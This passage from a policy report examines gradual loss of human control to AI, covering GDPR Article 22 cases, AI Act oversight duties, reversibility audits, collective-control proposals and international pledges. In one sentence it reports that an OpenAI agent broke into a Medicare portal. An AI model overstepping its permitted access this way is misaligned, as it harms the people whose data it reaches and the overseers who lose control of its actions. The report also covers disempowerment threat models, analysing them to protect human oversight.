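Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. If the police had been automated by then, the unrest might come too late. The critique is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly and everywhere, but a weaker reason to think that people would stop it.

### AI as a normal technology

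In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI, like electricity, to change society profoundly but slowly. Before a new capability affects society, companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to shape the result.

This view mainly denies the third step, at least for the foreseeable future. AI will not soon remove the need for people, because the obstacles lie outside the AI and a more capable model does not overcome them. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the cost. In 2024 most American doctors in one survey used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Doctors also face malpractice suits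 and professional codes if they hand over decisions carelessly. (AI has improved a great deal since then, so the survey is poor evidence about doctors today.)

Air traffic control may be a misleading example, because a national service has no competitor that could take over its traffic. Trading firms do have competitors, and they have automated so much that nobody can review individual orders. If adoption is faster where competition is stronger, the fourth step looks more plausible.

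Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right values. Even if this is true, the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe could still happen with perfectly obedient machines. Slow change does not rule out a loss that is gradual by definition, but it does give people time to intervene, which both sides agree is still possible. They disagree about whether institutions will use that time or whether competition will force them to automate instead.

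Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### What would count as evidence?

| Disputed claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI removes the need for people | Workers' share of US income, steady at around 60% for over a century, falls year after year while output grows | People displaced by AI keep finding other work at similar pay |
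| Competition punishes restraint | Firms and countries that keep people in charge fall behind and give up | They keep up for a decade or more |
| Governments that need people less also heed them less | As AI companies pay a larger share of taxes, policy follows public opinion less than in similar countries | Policy follows public opinion as closely as before |
| Losses reinforce one another | Backlash against AI grows, but changes fewer and fewer decisions | Strikes, elections or laws return decisions to people, and the change lasts |
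| Dependence has a threshold | Skills fall sharply once AI passes a certain level, and stay low after people stop using it | Skills fall slowly and recover |

Evidence matching the right-hand column of the first two rows would most support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and evidence matching the right-hand column of the fourth row would most support Jedlička's. The third row is the hardest to study, because few countries will get much of their revenue from AI companies at first, and those that do may differ from the rest in other ways.

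A few uneventful years would be weak evidence against either view, because Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity to hide the loss and Jedlička expects revolts to come without warning. Researchers could test the last row sooner by having hospitals that use AI in colonoscopies switch it off for three months, then checking whether doctors again find as many growths as they did before they had it.

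## Can individual rights give people back control?

Lawmakers have tried to keep people in control by giving them individual rights against automated decisions. With such rights, the baker whose income fell while she was in hospital could ask why her bank then refused her a loan for an oven, demand that a person look at her application again, or insist from the start that a person decide. These rights would give her different amounts of control at different times.

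### Review, opting out and exclusion

*The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms of this right. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some version of it.

- *Review:* a machine decides, and the person affected can then ask a human to look at the case again and change the result.
- *Opting out:* the person can ask beforehand for a human to decide instead.
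- *Exclusion:* the law keeps machines out of certain decisions altogether, whatever the people concerned would prefer.

Review is useful when an automated decision didn't take into account something a person would notice, such as the baker's stay in hospital. But it only gives her a second chance to persuade the person who makes the decision, and she may be without an oven for weeks while she tries.

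A right to opt out applies before an automated decision is made. The White House's nonbinding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included it as a principle. Its value depends on the alternative. If a baker needs a loan because her oven has broken, and the software takes five minutes while a loan officer takes six weeks, she will probably choose the software. She also has to choose before she knows which would treat her better.

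France introduced an early form of exclusion in 1978, when it barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess a person's behaviour. The rule protects even people who have never heard of it, because they do not have to invoke it. But a defendant who trusts software more than the local judge cannot choose to have the software decide.

These rights often come with a right to an explanation. An explanation does not change a decision by itself, but it can make the other rights usable, since the baker cannot contest a refusal effectively without knowing the reason for it. It can help even if the refusal was correct. Practical control includes setting attainable goals, and an applicant who learns that no bank is likely to lend her €15,000 this year can look for a second-hand oven instead.

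### Article 22, condition by condition

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them seriously. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, separates three conditions, all of which must hold:

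1. *There is a decision about a person.* Refusing someone a loan is an obvious example.
2. *The decision is based solely on automated processing.* In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities advised that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. An officer who confirms every score therefore does not take the decision out of Article 22.
3. *It has legal or similarly significant effects.* Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. For similarly significant effects, the GDPR gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human involvement.

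Even when all three conditions hold, an organisation may leave the decision to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the organisation relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Software may use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, for these decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

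Article 22 bars machines from making important decisions unless an exception applies, in which case it mostly offers people a review of the decision. The authorities read this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains, and the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023.

### Two rulings on credit scores

That 2023 case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. If the judges had agreed, she could have been left without an explanation, because the agency would not have counted as the decision-maker and the lender could not explain the score. They ruled instead that producing a score is itself an automated decision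 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Rijo points out, this brought credit agencies, as well as lenders, within Article 22.

The ruling leaves some room for argument about what "strongly" means. A lender that refuses almost everyone below a certain score clearly meets the standard, but one that treats the score as a minor factor among ten probably does not.

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the court ruled that the company that ran the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. A company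 that wants to protect a trade secret must still submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

Lazar wants officials to give a similar explanation. The baker would learn more from "we would have lent you the money if your income had not fallen" than from a list of 200 weights. But several changes might have reversed the refusal, such as a higher income or an address in another district. If the bank is allowed to choose which one to mention, it has an incentive to pick the least embarrassing.

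### The baker's loan under these rules

Suppose the baker receives a refusal by email and decides to fight it.

1. She uses her right of access to ask whether software made the decision, and on what basis. The bank replies that the four-month fall in her income was decisive.
2. She argues that the decision was solely automated. If the software sent the refusal by itself, she is right. If a loan officer clicked "confirm", the answer depends on what the officer was able to do.
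3. The effect is significant, since a refused credit application is one of the GDPR's own examples.
4. The bank claims an exception, probably that it needs to automate such decisions in order to enter into loan contracts.
5. If the exception applies, she can demand a human review. She sends a letter from the hospital and her latest accounts, and the reviewer has to consider them but may still refuse the loan.
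6. If the bank drew strongly on a credit agency's score, she can also turn to the agency.

A Dutch case suggests how a court might approach the second step. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers after its systems flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that for three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Information and authority are two of the things the loan officer needs for practical control. An officer who has never spoken to the baker and is not allowed to overrule the software would probably fail the same test.

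The hospital letter contains health data, so using it in an automated decision would normally require the baker's explicit consent. A fully automated system will therefore probably lack the fact most likely to save her application.

If the officer did weigh the application but made a mistake, Article 22 does not help, even if the software influenced her. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a person made the final decision. The baker could ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that the EU has postponed some of the Act's deadlines, so she might have to wait. Article 86 entitles her only to an explanation, not to a new decision.

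### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording for Article 22, which makes two changes:

- It drops the phrase "right not to be subject" and provides instead that organisations may use solely automated decisions only in the three situations that are now exceptions.
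- It allows a decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

The second change would probably matter more to the baker. Suppose her bank receives only 30 loan applications a month. At present she can argue that automation is not necessary because an officer could read them all. Under the Commission's proposal, that argument alone would no longer defeat the bank's claim that automation is necessary. She could still demand a review, because the proposal would not change that part of Article 22.

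Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the Commission's proposals to four past workplace cases, including the Uber deactivations. According to Turki, they conclude that Uber would have had a stronger case, since it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. The institute represents workers' interests, but this conclusion follows fairly directly from the proposals' wording. Uber might still have lost, because it would still have had to let drivers contest the decision.

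The Commission also wants to let organisations refuse or charge for requests for personal data if people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. This could weaken the right to an explanation because, according to Rijo, most people discover through access requests that software decided their case. A bank might argue that the baker only wants evidence for a lawsuit. The Council, which represents the member states, narrowed the proposal in its February 2026 draft by requiring the organisation to demonstrate an "abusive intention".

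The member states have been less consistent about Article 22 itself. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the February draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to leave the article's structure alone. By June, the draft again included part of the Commission's idea. The introductory text of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, but adds that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. According to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, the member states did not adopt this draft in June because eight of them, led by Germany, wanted more time.

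The member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and lets companies train AI on it without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", although people can object. White's summary of the main GDPR changes, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, doesn't mention Article 22. The June draft is therefore the clearest sign of what the member states want for that article, though they may have changed the wording since.

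The European Parliament has not agreed on a position. Ströbele Romero (2026) wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political camps were still far apart in early October, and KIberblick expects a decision in February 2027. Parliament and the member states must then negotiate a common text, with the Commission taking part. Article 22 applies unchanged until they finish.

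Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposes. Since 5 February 2026, its data protection law has generally permitted significant automated decisions, with safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data. A British bank can therefore automate its lending without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions. A British baker who is refused a loan can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision, so she may notice little difference. The people who lose most are those who would never complain, because a ban would protect them even if they did nothing.

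### Shany's case for a new human right

Legislators can weaken a right in ordinary law by amending the law. The legal scholar Yuval Shany argues in *From digital rights to international human rights* that the right to a human decision is becoming a human right, which would make it harder to weaken. Everyone would have it regardless of nationality or conduct, nobody could revoke it, and states would have to protect people from companies as well as from officials. It could still have limits, as most human rights do.

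Shany points out that it is hard to derive this right from existing ones, such as privacy or due process, so international law would need a new one. The case for it has three parts, which follow the way lawmakers have justified new human rights in the past:

- *Moral claims.* Automated decisions can be arbitrary or discriminatory, and those affected often cannot take part in them or hold anyone accountable. Some critics also consider it incompatible with human dignity to judge a person by a "data shadow", without empathy.
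- *An analysis of the problem.* AI is spreading quickly into new areas of life with uncertain effects. Its use by police and judges causes particular concern.
- *Political support.* Versions of the right have spread well beyond Europe. A Chinese law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of important automated decisions and reject those made solely by software. An African Union convention containing the right came into force in June 2023.

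This is good evidence that governments may recognise such a right, but weaker evidence that they should. Shany (2023) accepts in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* that these criteria are mostly descriptive, because they show how people have justified new rights and not which justifications are sound. The political support is also weaker than the list suggests, because some of these laws ban certain decisions, some let people opt out, and others offer an appeal. States that agree on the words "human decision" could still disagree about whether the baker may stop software from handling her application or only complain afterwards.

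Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, recommends that states begin with informal standards instead of a binding treaty. This could help them agree on one version of the right. But people would have less to rely on in court for some time, and the protection from later amendments would have to wait for a more binding instrument.

### What if people decide worse, or nobody asks?

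A right to a human decision could leave people with worse decisions. Shany recognises that people may have good reasons to demand AI that performs better than humans, for example under the right to the highest attainable standard of health. Human overseers can also discriminate, as the professionals in the EU's hiring and lending experiment did both with and without software.

This is a strong objection to excluding machines from decisions they make well, but a weaker one to review, because most people will ask for a review only if they are unhappy with the machine's decision. Even so, review mostly corrects the mistakes people complain about. Applicants wrongly refused a loan may complain, but those given one they cannot afford probably won't.

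Good reviewers may also make little difference if few people ask for a review. To use the right to a review, a person has to know that software was involved, know that the right exists and think a challenge is worth the effort. As an invented example, suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 loan applicants a year, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 3% of those refused ask for a review. If the wrongly refused are no more likely to ask than the rest, 30 of them will ask. Reviewers who catch 80% of mistakes will correct 24 refusals and leave 976 wrongful ones in place. Even if 30% of the wrongly refused asked, 760 would still go without their loans. If all the mistakes came from one fault in the software, fixing it would help all 1,000.

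*The right to human decision* also points out that the line between "human" and "AI" decisions is not always clear. A reviewer might paste the baker's letter into a chatbot and adopt its recommendation. Like many of the analysts Herdagdelen and colleagues studied, she might even believe she reached the conclusion herself. The SCHUFA ruling deals with part of this problem, because a court can ask how strongly the reviewer drew on the machine's output. But that is hard to measure in a single case, and a reviewer who read the advice carefully and agreed with it may look much like one who adopted it without reading it.

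Courts could focus less on whether a human made the decision and more on what the reviewer was able to do. The Dutch court took a step towards this when it examined the information and authority that Uber's reviewers had. It could also have asked how much time they had for each case and how often they had changed an outcome. A bank whose reviewers had upheld all of the last 5,000 refusals would then have to explain why.

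### Can rights used one by one repair a collective loss?

In the imaginary country where a housing law failed to increase lending, every rejected applicant could use all of these rights. Each might receive an honest explanation and a careful review, and most refusals might be correct under the banks' rules, but Parliament would still not get the increase in lending it voted for. The rights let people question how a rule applies to them, whereas voters and their representatives wanted to change what the rule achieves.

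Some losses of control also involve no decision about any particular person. When an AI system chooses which letters the transport minister reads, the people whose letters it leaves out lose some influence. Article 22 of the GDPR gives them no right to contest this, because leaving out a letter has no legal or similarly significant effect on its author.

Even when individuals win their cases, their victories may not protect others. Robodebt continued for years despite tribunal decisions against it. Each successful recipient got rid of a debt, but the department did not have to apply the tribunal's reasoning to anyone else. Shany similarly argues that human rights bodies' victim-by-victim enforcement is largely ineffective when AI harms many people in ways they cannot see.

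But one person's complaint sometimes changes the rules for everyone. The woman who challenged SCHUFA wanted to know about her own score, and her case now affects credit agencies throughout the EU. People can also pool what they learn. According to Turki, six Uber drivers used their rights of access to find out how the platform matched, priced and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose some of this, including meaningful information about certain automated decisions. Data from several hundred drivers could show that a software change had cut everyone's pay, when a single driver might see only an unlucky week.

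The dispute over access requests may therefore matter more for collective control than the wording of Article 22. Under the Commission's proposal, Uber could try to refuse requests from drivers gathering evidence for a pay dispute, on the grounds that they have a purpose other than protecting their data.

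## Which institutions could keep collective decisions in human hands?

Winning a case against an automated decision usually leaves the system that made it running. To change the system or keep it out of a decision, people need institutions that can act before anyone complains. The main proposals protect different requirements of control. Some help people set goals or run a working control loop, while others preserve a variety of responses or keep the goals of an institution's parts in line with those of the whole. All have drawbacks, and any could become a formality.

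### Legal duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software used in hiring, lending, policing and public benefits. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
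- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar

If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to arrest or deportation.

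Article 14 mainly protects the control loop by helping people notice faults and intervene. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and gives overseers no reason to disagree with the machine's output. A benefits office could buy software with a well-designed stop button and still give its reviewers only 67.5 seconds for each claim.

Adding more reviewers does not guarantee better oversight. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026, which advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people thought the slogan mocked the country's pro-democracy movement, and the company fired its chief executive. A generative AI tool had allegedly written the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without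 getting approval.

Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect six days earlier and postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it also softened a duty to train staff, so that organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

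Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mostly provide extra time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so critics who want stronger oversight would object to the delay for the opposite reason.

Some systems may be exempt from the duty for much longer. If a supplier sells the first copy of a lending system in November 2027, a bank could install another copy in 2029 without Article 14 applying to it, provided the design has not changed significantly. For certain high-risk systems used by public authorities, however, FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

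### Making an agency justify the system first

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring people to oversee software can make matters worse. Green thinks the evidence suggests that people cannot do the required oversight. The rules still make the software look safe, so agencies can adopt flawed systems that they would otherwise have had to defend. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

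The first part of this argument is a little too strong, since staff at the American child-abuse hotline did resist some faulty scores. The second part holds even if overseers sometimes succeed, because an agency can satisfy the rule without finding out whether they do.

Green would instead require the agency to justify the system before using it. The agency would have to show that software is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the system only with democratic approval.

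Under such a rule, the Australian department behind Robodebt might have had to test income averaging against 500 closed files in which employers had already confirmed people's fortnightly pay. Because almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, the method would probably have failed within days. Parliament could then have learned, before anyone received a demand for repayment, that the software did not follow the law.

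This kind of review lets people decide whether to automate, which protects their ability to set goals, and it checks that the department's goals match Parliament's. Its main drawback is delay. If the new software is better than the existing procedure, applicants continue to suffer from the old procedure's mistakes until the review ends.

The review could also become a formality if the agency tested only easy cases and a committee approved a long report that nobody had read. Officials ignored legal advice about Robodebt, so the reviewers would need the power to refuse approval. They would also have to repeat the review after major updates, because an earlier approval means little once the supplier has rebuilt the system.

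### RAND's proposals

Moon and Boudreaux recommend four measures based on their method of counting decisive coalitions:

- *Agency evaluations* would test how an AI system affects people's part in decisions. Existing tests cover a system's capabilities, safety and alignment instead.
- *Participation thresholds* would set a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions, such as those in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure.
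- *Tracking over time* would record how the human share of decisive coalitions changes.
- *Reversibility benchmarks* would assess whether an organisation could restore human decision-making.

A participation threshold can easily measure the wrong thing. In the invented grants committee, people make up a larger share of the members when one AI holds a veto than when two AIs have ordinary votes, but they can award a grant on their own only in the second version. A better rule would require that people can make decisions by themselves and change the rules without an AI's consent.

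Such a rule would preserve people's ability to set goals, but it would slow decisions and require more staff. It could still become a formality, because people who can outvote an AI may adopt its arguments without noticing, as the professional analysts did. Agency evaluations are meant to detect this, so the threshold would work better alongside them.

Tracking how much influence staff have over decisions costs less, but an organisation has little reason to publish figures that show that influence falling. Even published figures could go unread. A legislature could prevent this by deciding in advance how large a fall would require it to hold a debate and a vote.

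### A rehearsal for the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office still has its five reviewers, who work 750 hours a month between them, but now lets software decide nearly all of its 40,000 monthly claims. A reversibility test might work as follows:

1. Parliament sets the standard in advance. Staff must decide at least 90% of claims correctly by hand, and the office must be able to return to deciding every claim by hand within a year.
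2. An outside auditor chooses a month without warning and withholds a random tenth of the claims from the software. Staff decide these 4,000 claims from the office's own records, without access to the supplier's system.
3. Independent experts check 200 of these decisions and 200 of the software's, without knowing which are which.
4. The auditor calculates how long a full return to human decisions would take.

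Suppose the staff get 84% right and need six minutes per claim, up from four before the office automated. The test takes 400 hours, more than half of their working hours that month. Deciding all 40,000 claims at this speed would take 4,000 hours, or 27 reviewers, 22 more than the office has. If it can train eight people at a time and each course takes nine months, the return would take 27 months, and the office would fail on both counts.

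Parliament could then tell it to train reserve staff, or to have people decide a share of claims every month so they stay in practice. Chin and colleagues similarly advise organisations to give AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps and have a fallback for whatever the AI was doing. They suggest treating the AI like an employee whom managers can promote, demote or fire.

The test protects variety because it preserves a response if the software fails or its supplier becomes unacceptable. Applicants bear part of the burden. If the software gets 95% of claims right, the test produces about 640 wrong decisions among the 4,000 claims, compared with about 200 if the software had decided them. The office should therefore run the software on the same claims afterwards and recheck every disagreement before it pays or refuses anyone.

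The auditor gives no warning because an office that knew the test date could pass by borrowing experienced staff. The test would not measure whether a government wanted to go back, and a lack of will is the main obstacle in the model by Park and colleagues.

### Giving the public a say in how AI is built

Oversight and rehearsals leave the goals of the software to whoever built it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose "collective control", in which everyone whom a system affects could influence its development. They identify several points where people could have a say:

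- whether anyone should build a system for this purpose at all
- which data developers collect and train it on
- how annotators label the data
- which kind of model developers choose, since this affects how explainable it is and how much energy it uses
- what the system tries to achieve, and how it trades accuracy against fairness, safety or cost
- how it behaves once it is in use

The proposal treats each of these as a problem in social choice theory, and the finished system as a "social choice function", a rule that takes people's preferences and returns a decision. Researchers can then check the rule against axioms, which are conditions a good rule should meet. For example, the rule should not choose one option if everyone prefers another.

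Reasonable voting rules can produce different results from the same preferences. Suppose a panel of 100 residents has to decide how readily the benefits software should treat claims as suspicious. Forty want a strict setting, 25 want a medium one and 35 want a lenient one. The strict and lenient groups both prefer medium to the opposite extreme.

- If the setting with the most first choices wins, the software will be strict, with 40 votes.
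- If the residents compare the settings two at a time, medium beats strict by 60 to 40 and lenient by 65 to 35.
- If the 35 who want it lenient are the only people who have ever claimed benefits, and their votes count double because the software affects them most, lenient wins with 70 votes against 65 for the other two together.

The residents' opinions are the same in all three cases. Bachmann and colleagues accept that groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and think people should set those weights democratically too. They suggest that a council advised by experts could do this, but someone would still have to choose the council.

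No improved voting rule would remove every trade-off. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can always meet three modest-sounding conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options without regard to a third, and not letting one person dictate the result. Someone has to decide which condition to relax, and a developer who decides alone has a form of agenda control.

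Collective control protects people's ability to set goals and helps align the software's goals with theirs. But it takes a lot of time, and few residents can judge model designs. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent residents on technical questions, although these representatives might have their own goals. The paper offers a framework for analysis, so it doesn't recommend particular procedures or test any with real participants.

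Collective control could easily become a formality if people were consulted about everything except whether to build the system. People can also contribute to a system without having a say in what it is for. For example, anyone who has solved an online puzzle to prove that they are human may have helped to train an AI model.

### From personal habits to the largest AI companies

Institutions depend on people who can still think for themselves. Chin and colleagues cite experiments in which people practised fractions with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. In a study of management consultants, those who gave AI only selected parts of a task improved their professional skills, while those who also left the judgement to AI learned nothing new. Chin and colleagues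 suggest spreading better habits through "AI-Smart" campaigns modelled on SunSmart, which taught Australians to protect themselves from the sun.

They and Kulveit and colleagues also propose measures for organisations, countries and humanity as a whole:

| Measure | Requirement it protects | Main cost | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People regularly review their goals without using AI (Chin and colleagues) | Setting goals | Time and effort | They repeat what a chatbot told them last week |
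| AI provides analysis but does not propose an organisation's strategic goals (Chin and colleagues) | Setting goals | Slower planning | The analysis leaves only one goal looking sensible |
| Governments tax AI revenue and subsidise human participation in key sectors (Kulveit and colleagues) | Variety, by keeping people in practice | Lost output, and companies that move abroad | People keep their jobs but decide nothing |
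| AI delegates argue for people's interests at machine speed (Kulveit and colleagues) | Variety, by adding speed | Dependence on the delegates | People stop checking what their delegates agree to |
| Larger AI companies have heavier obligations (Chin and colleagues) | Variety, by limiting the harm one failure can do | Higher prices | Many suppliers sell models with the same weaknesses |

The last measure borrows from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators sorted the world's most important banks into five levels, each requiring a larger safety buffer than the one below. They keep the top level empty to deter banks from growing into it. Chin and colleagues see a similar concentration in AI, where by late 2025 three companies held an estimated 88% of the market for language models that businesses connect to their own software. Chin and colleagues would also help new companies enter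 the market. But a benefits office that bought from two suppliers might gain less variety than it expected, because companies train similar models on overlapping data.

Kulveit and colleagues also want better statistics, such as AI's share of national income, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws, which indicates whether people can still understand them. But they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. More direct democracy might not help, because a government that followed public opinion more closely would be more exposed if AI were distorting that opinion. They therefore call for research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests, though they say they have no convincing picture of what this would look like.

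### What have governments promised?

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to adopt it while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
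2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Current technology may not be able to keep more powerful AI systems under human control. Britain's AI Security Institute reported "significant limitations" in existing safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on such systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

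The United States and China also spoke about human control that month, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports both sides' general remarks. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports a more specific claim by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

| Statement | Form | What it requires so far |
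|---|---|---|
| Britain's four guardrails | Written, as one government's proposal | Nothing, until other countries agree on a text |
| China: the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks | No specific action |
| Trump: the two countries need some "joint guardrails" | Spoken | Unknown, because Trump gave no details |
| Bessent: humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Spoken, and absent from every written statement released after the talks | Some unspecified human involvement |

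Even a signed promise of "human control" would commit governments to little. It would not specify which humans have control, so a dictator could make it sincerely. It also would not specify how much a person has to do. If General Petraeus is right that a human made the final decision to strike the school in Minab, that strike already met the standard Bessent described.

Burnham's first guardrail has a similar gap, because the "we" whom AI should obey could mean voters, governments or the companies that build it. Burnham said more specifically that elected governments should shape the future of AI, but many G20 decisions also need the agreement of governments that were not freely elected. The guardrail covers the checking and overruling parts of the delegation test, but not whether people could take a task back.

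The second guardrail would be easier to turn into a real duty, because an outsider can check whether a company met a reporting deadline. In the same announcement, the British government promised a bill that would make operators of essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those who cut corners. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare portal, so a similar rule for AI incidents would have made a clear difference.

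Negotiators have about a year before the G20 summit, which Burnham will host in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), but the timetable could shift. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles.

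### What if those who keep people in charge fall behind?

All these measures require giving something up, and the more they require, the more people gain by evading them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps". If only some countries adopt them, the richest and most powerful countries may end up being the ones whose citizens have the least influence.

Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries each choose whether to keep people in charge of their armed forces or to automate. The invented scores show how good each result is for each country:

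| | B keeps people in charge | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A automates** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A scores one point more by automating, whether or not B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore automate and score 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if neither had automated.

A promise changes these scores only if breaking it can bring a penalty. Automating gains a country one point, so it stops being worthwhile once the penalty times the chance of detection exceeds one. If the penalty is two points, inspectors must catch more than half of all violations, and without inspections a penalty of any size has no effect.

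The scores may be wrong. Chin and colleagues agree that arms races can leave every side worse off, but warn that talk of an "AI race" may be more rhetoric than reality, and that companies selling military AI may exaggerate the threat. Suppose a country that automates alone scores only 2.5, because its systems make serious mistakes. It would then prefer to keep people in charge as long as the other country did the same, and a promise could be enough if each side believed the other. Governments that want a pledge to work therefore have an interest in finding out how much automation really helps, which Klarna learned only after cutting its staff.

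The problem is also less severe for many of the institutions that matter most to political agency. A benefits office, like air traffic control, has no competitor, and a parliament does not lose voters to faster parliaments abroad. Such bodies may still automate to save money, but they can keep people in charge if taxpayers are willing to pay. Banks do compete, so one bank that gave its loan officers more time might lose customers. If the law required every lender in the market to do so, none would lose customers to a less careful rival, though borrowers might pay more.

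Human control is hardest to secure in armed forces, because rival states answer to no common legislature and have good reasons to keep their systems secret. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could show them a system that waits for human approval, then remove that step with a software update after they leave.
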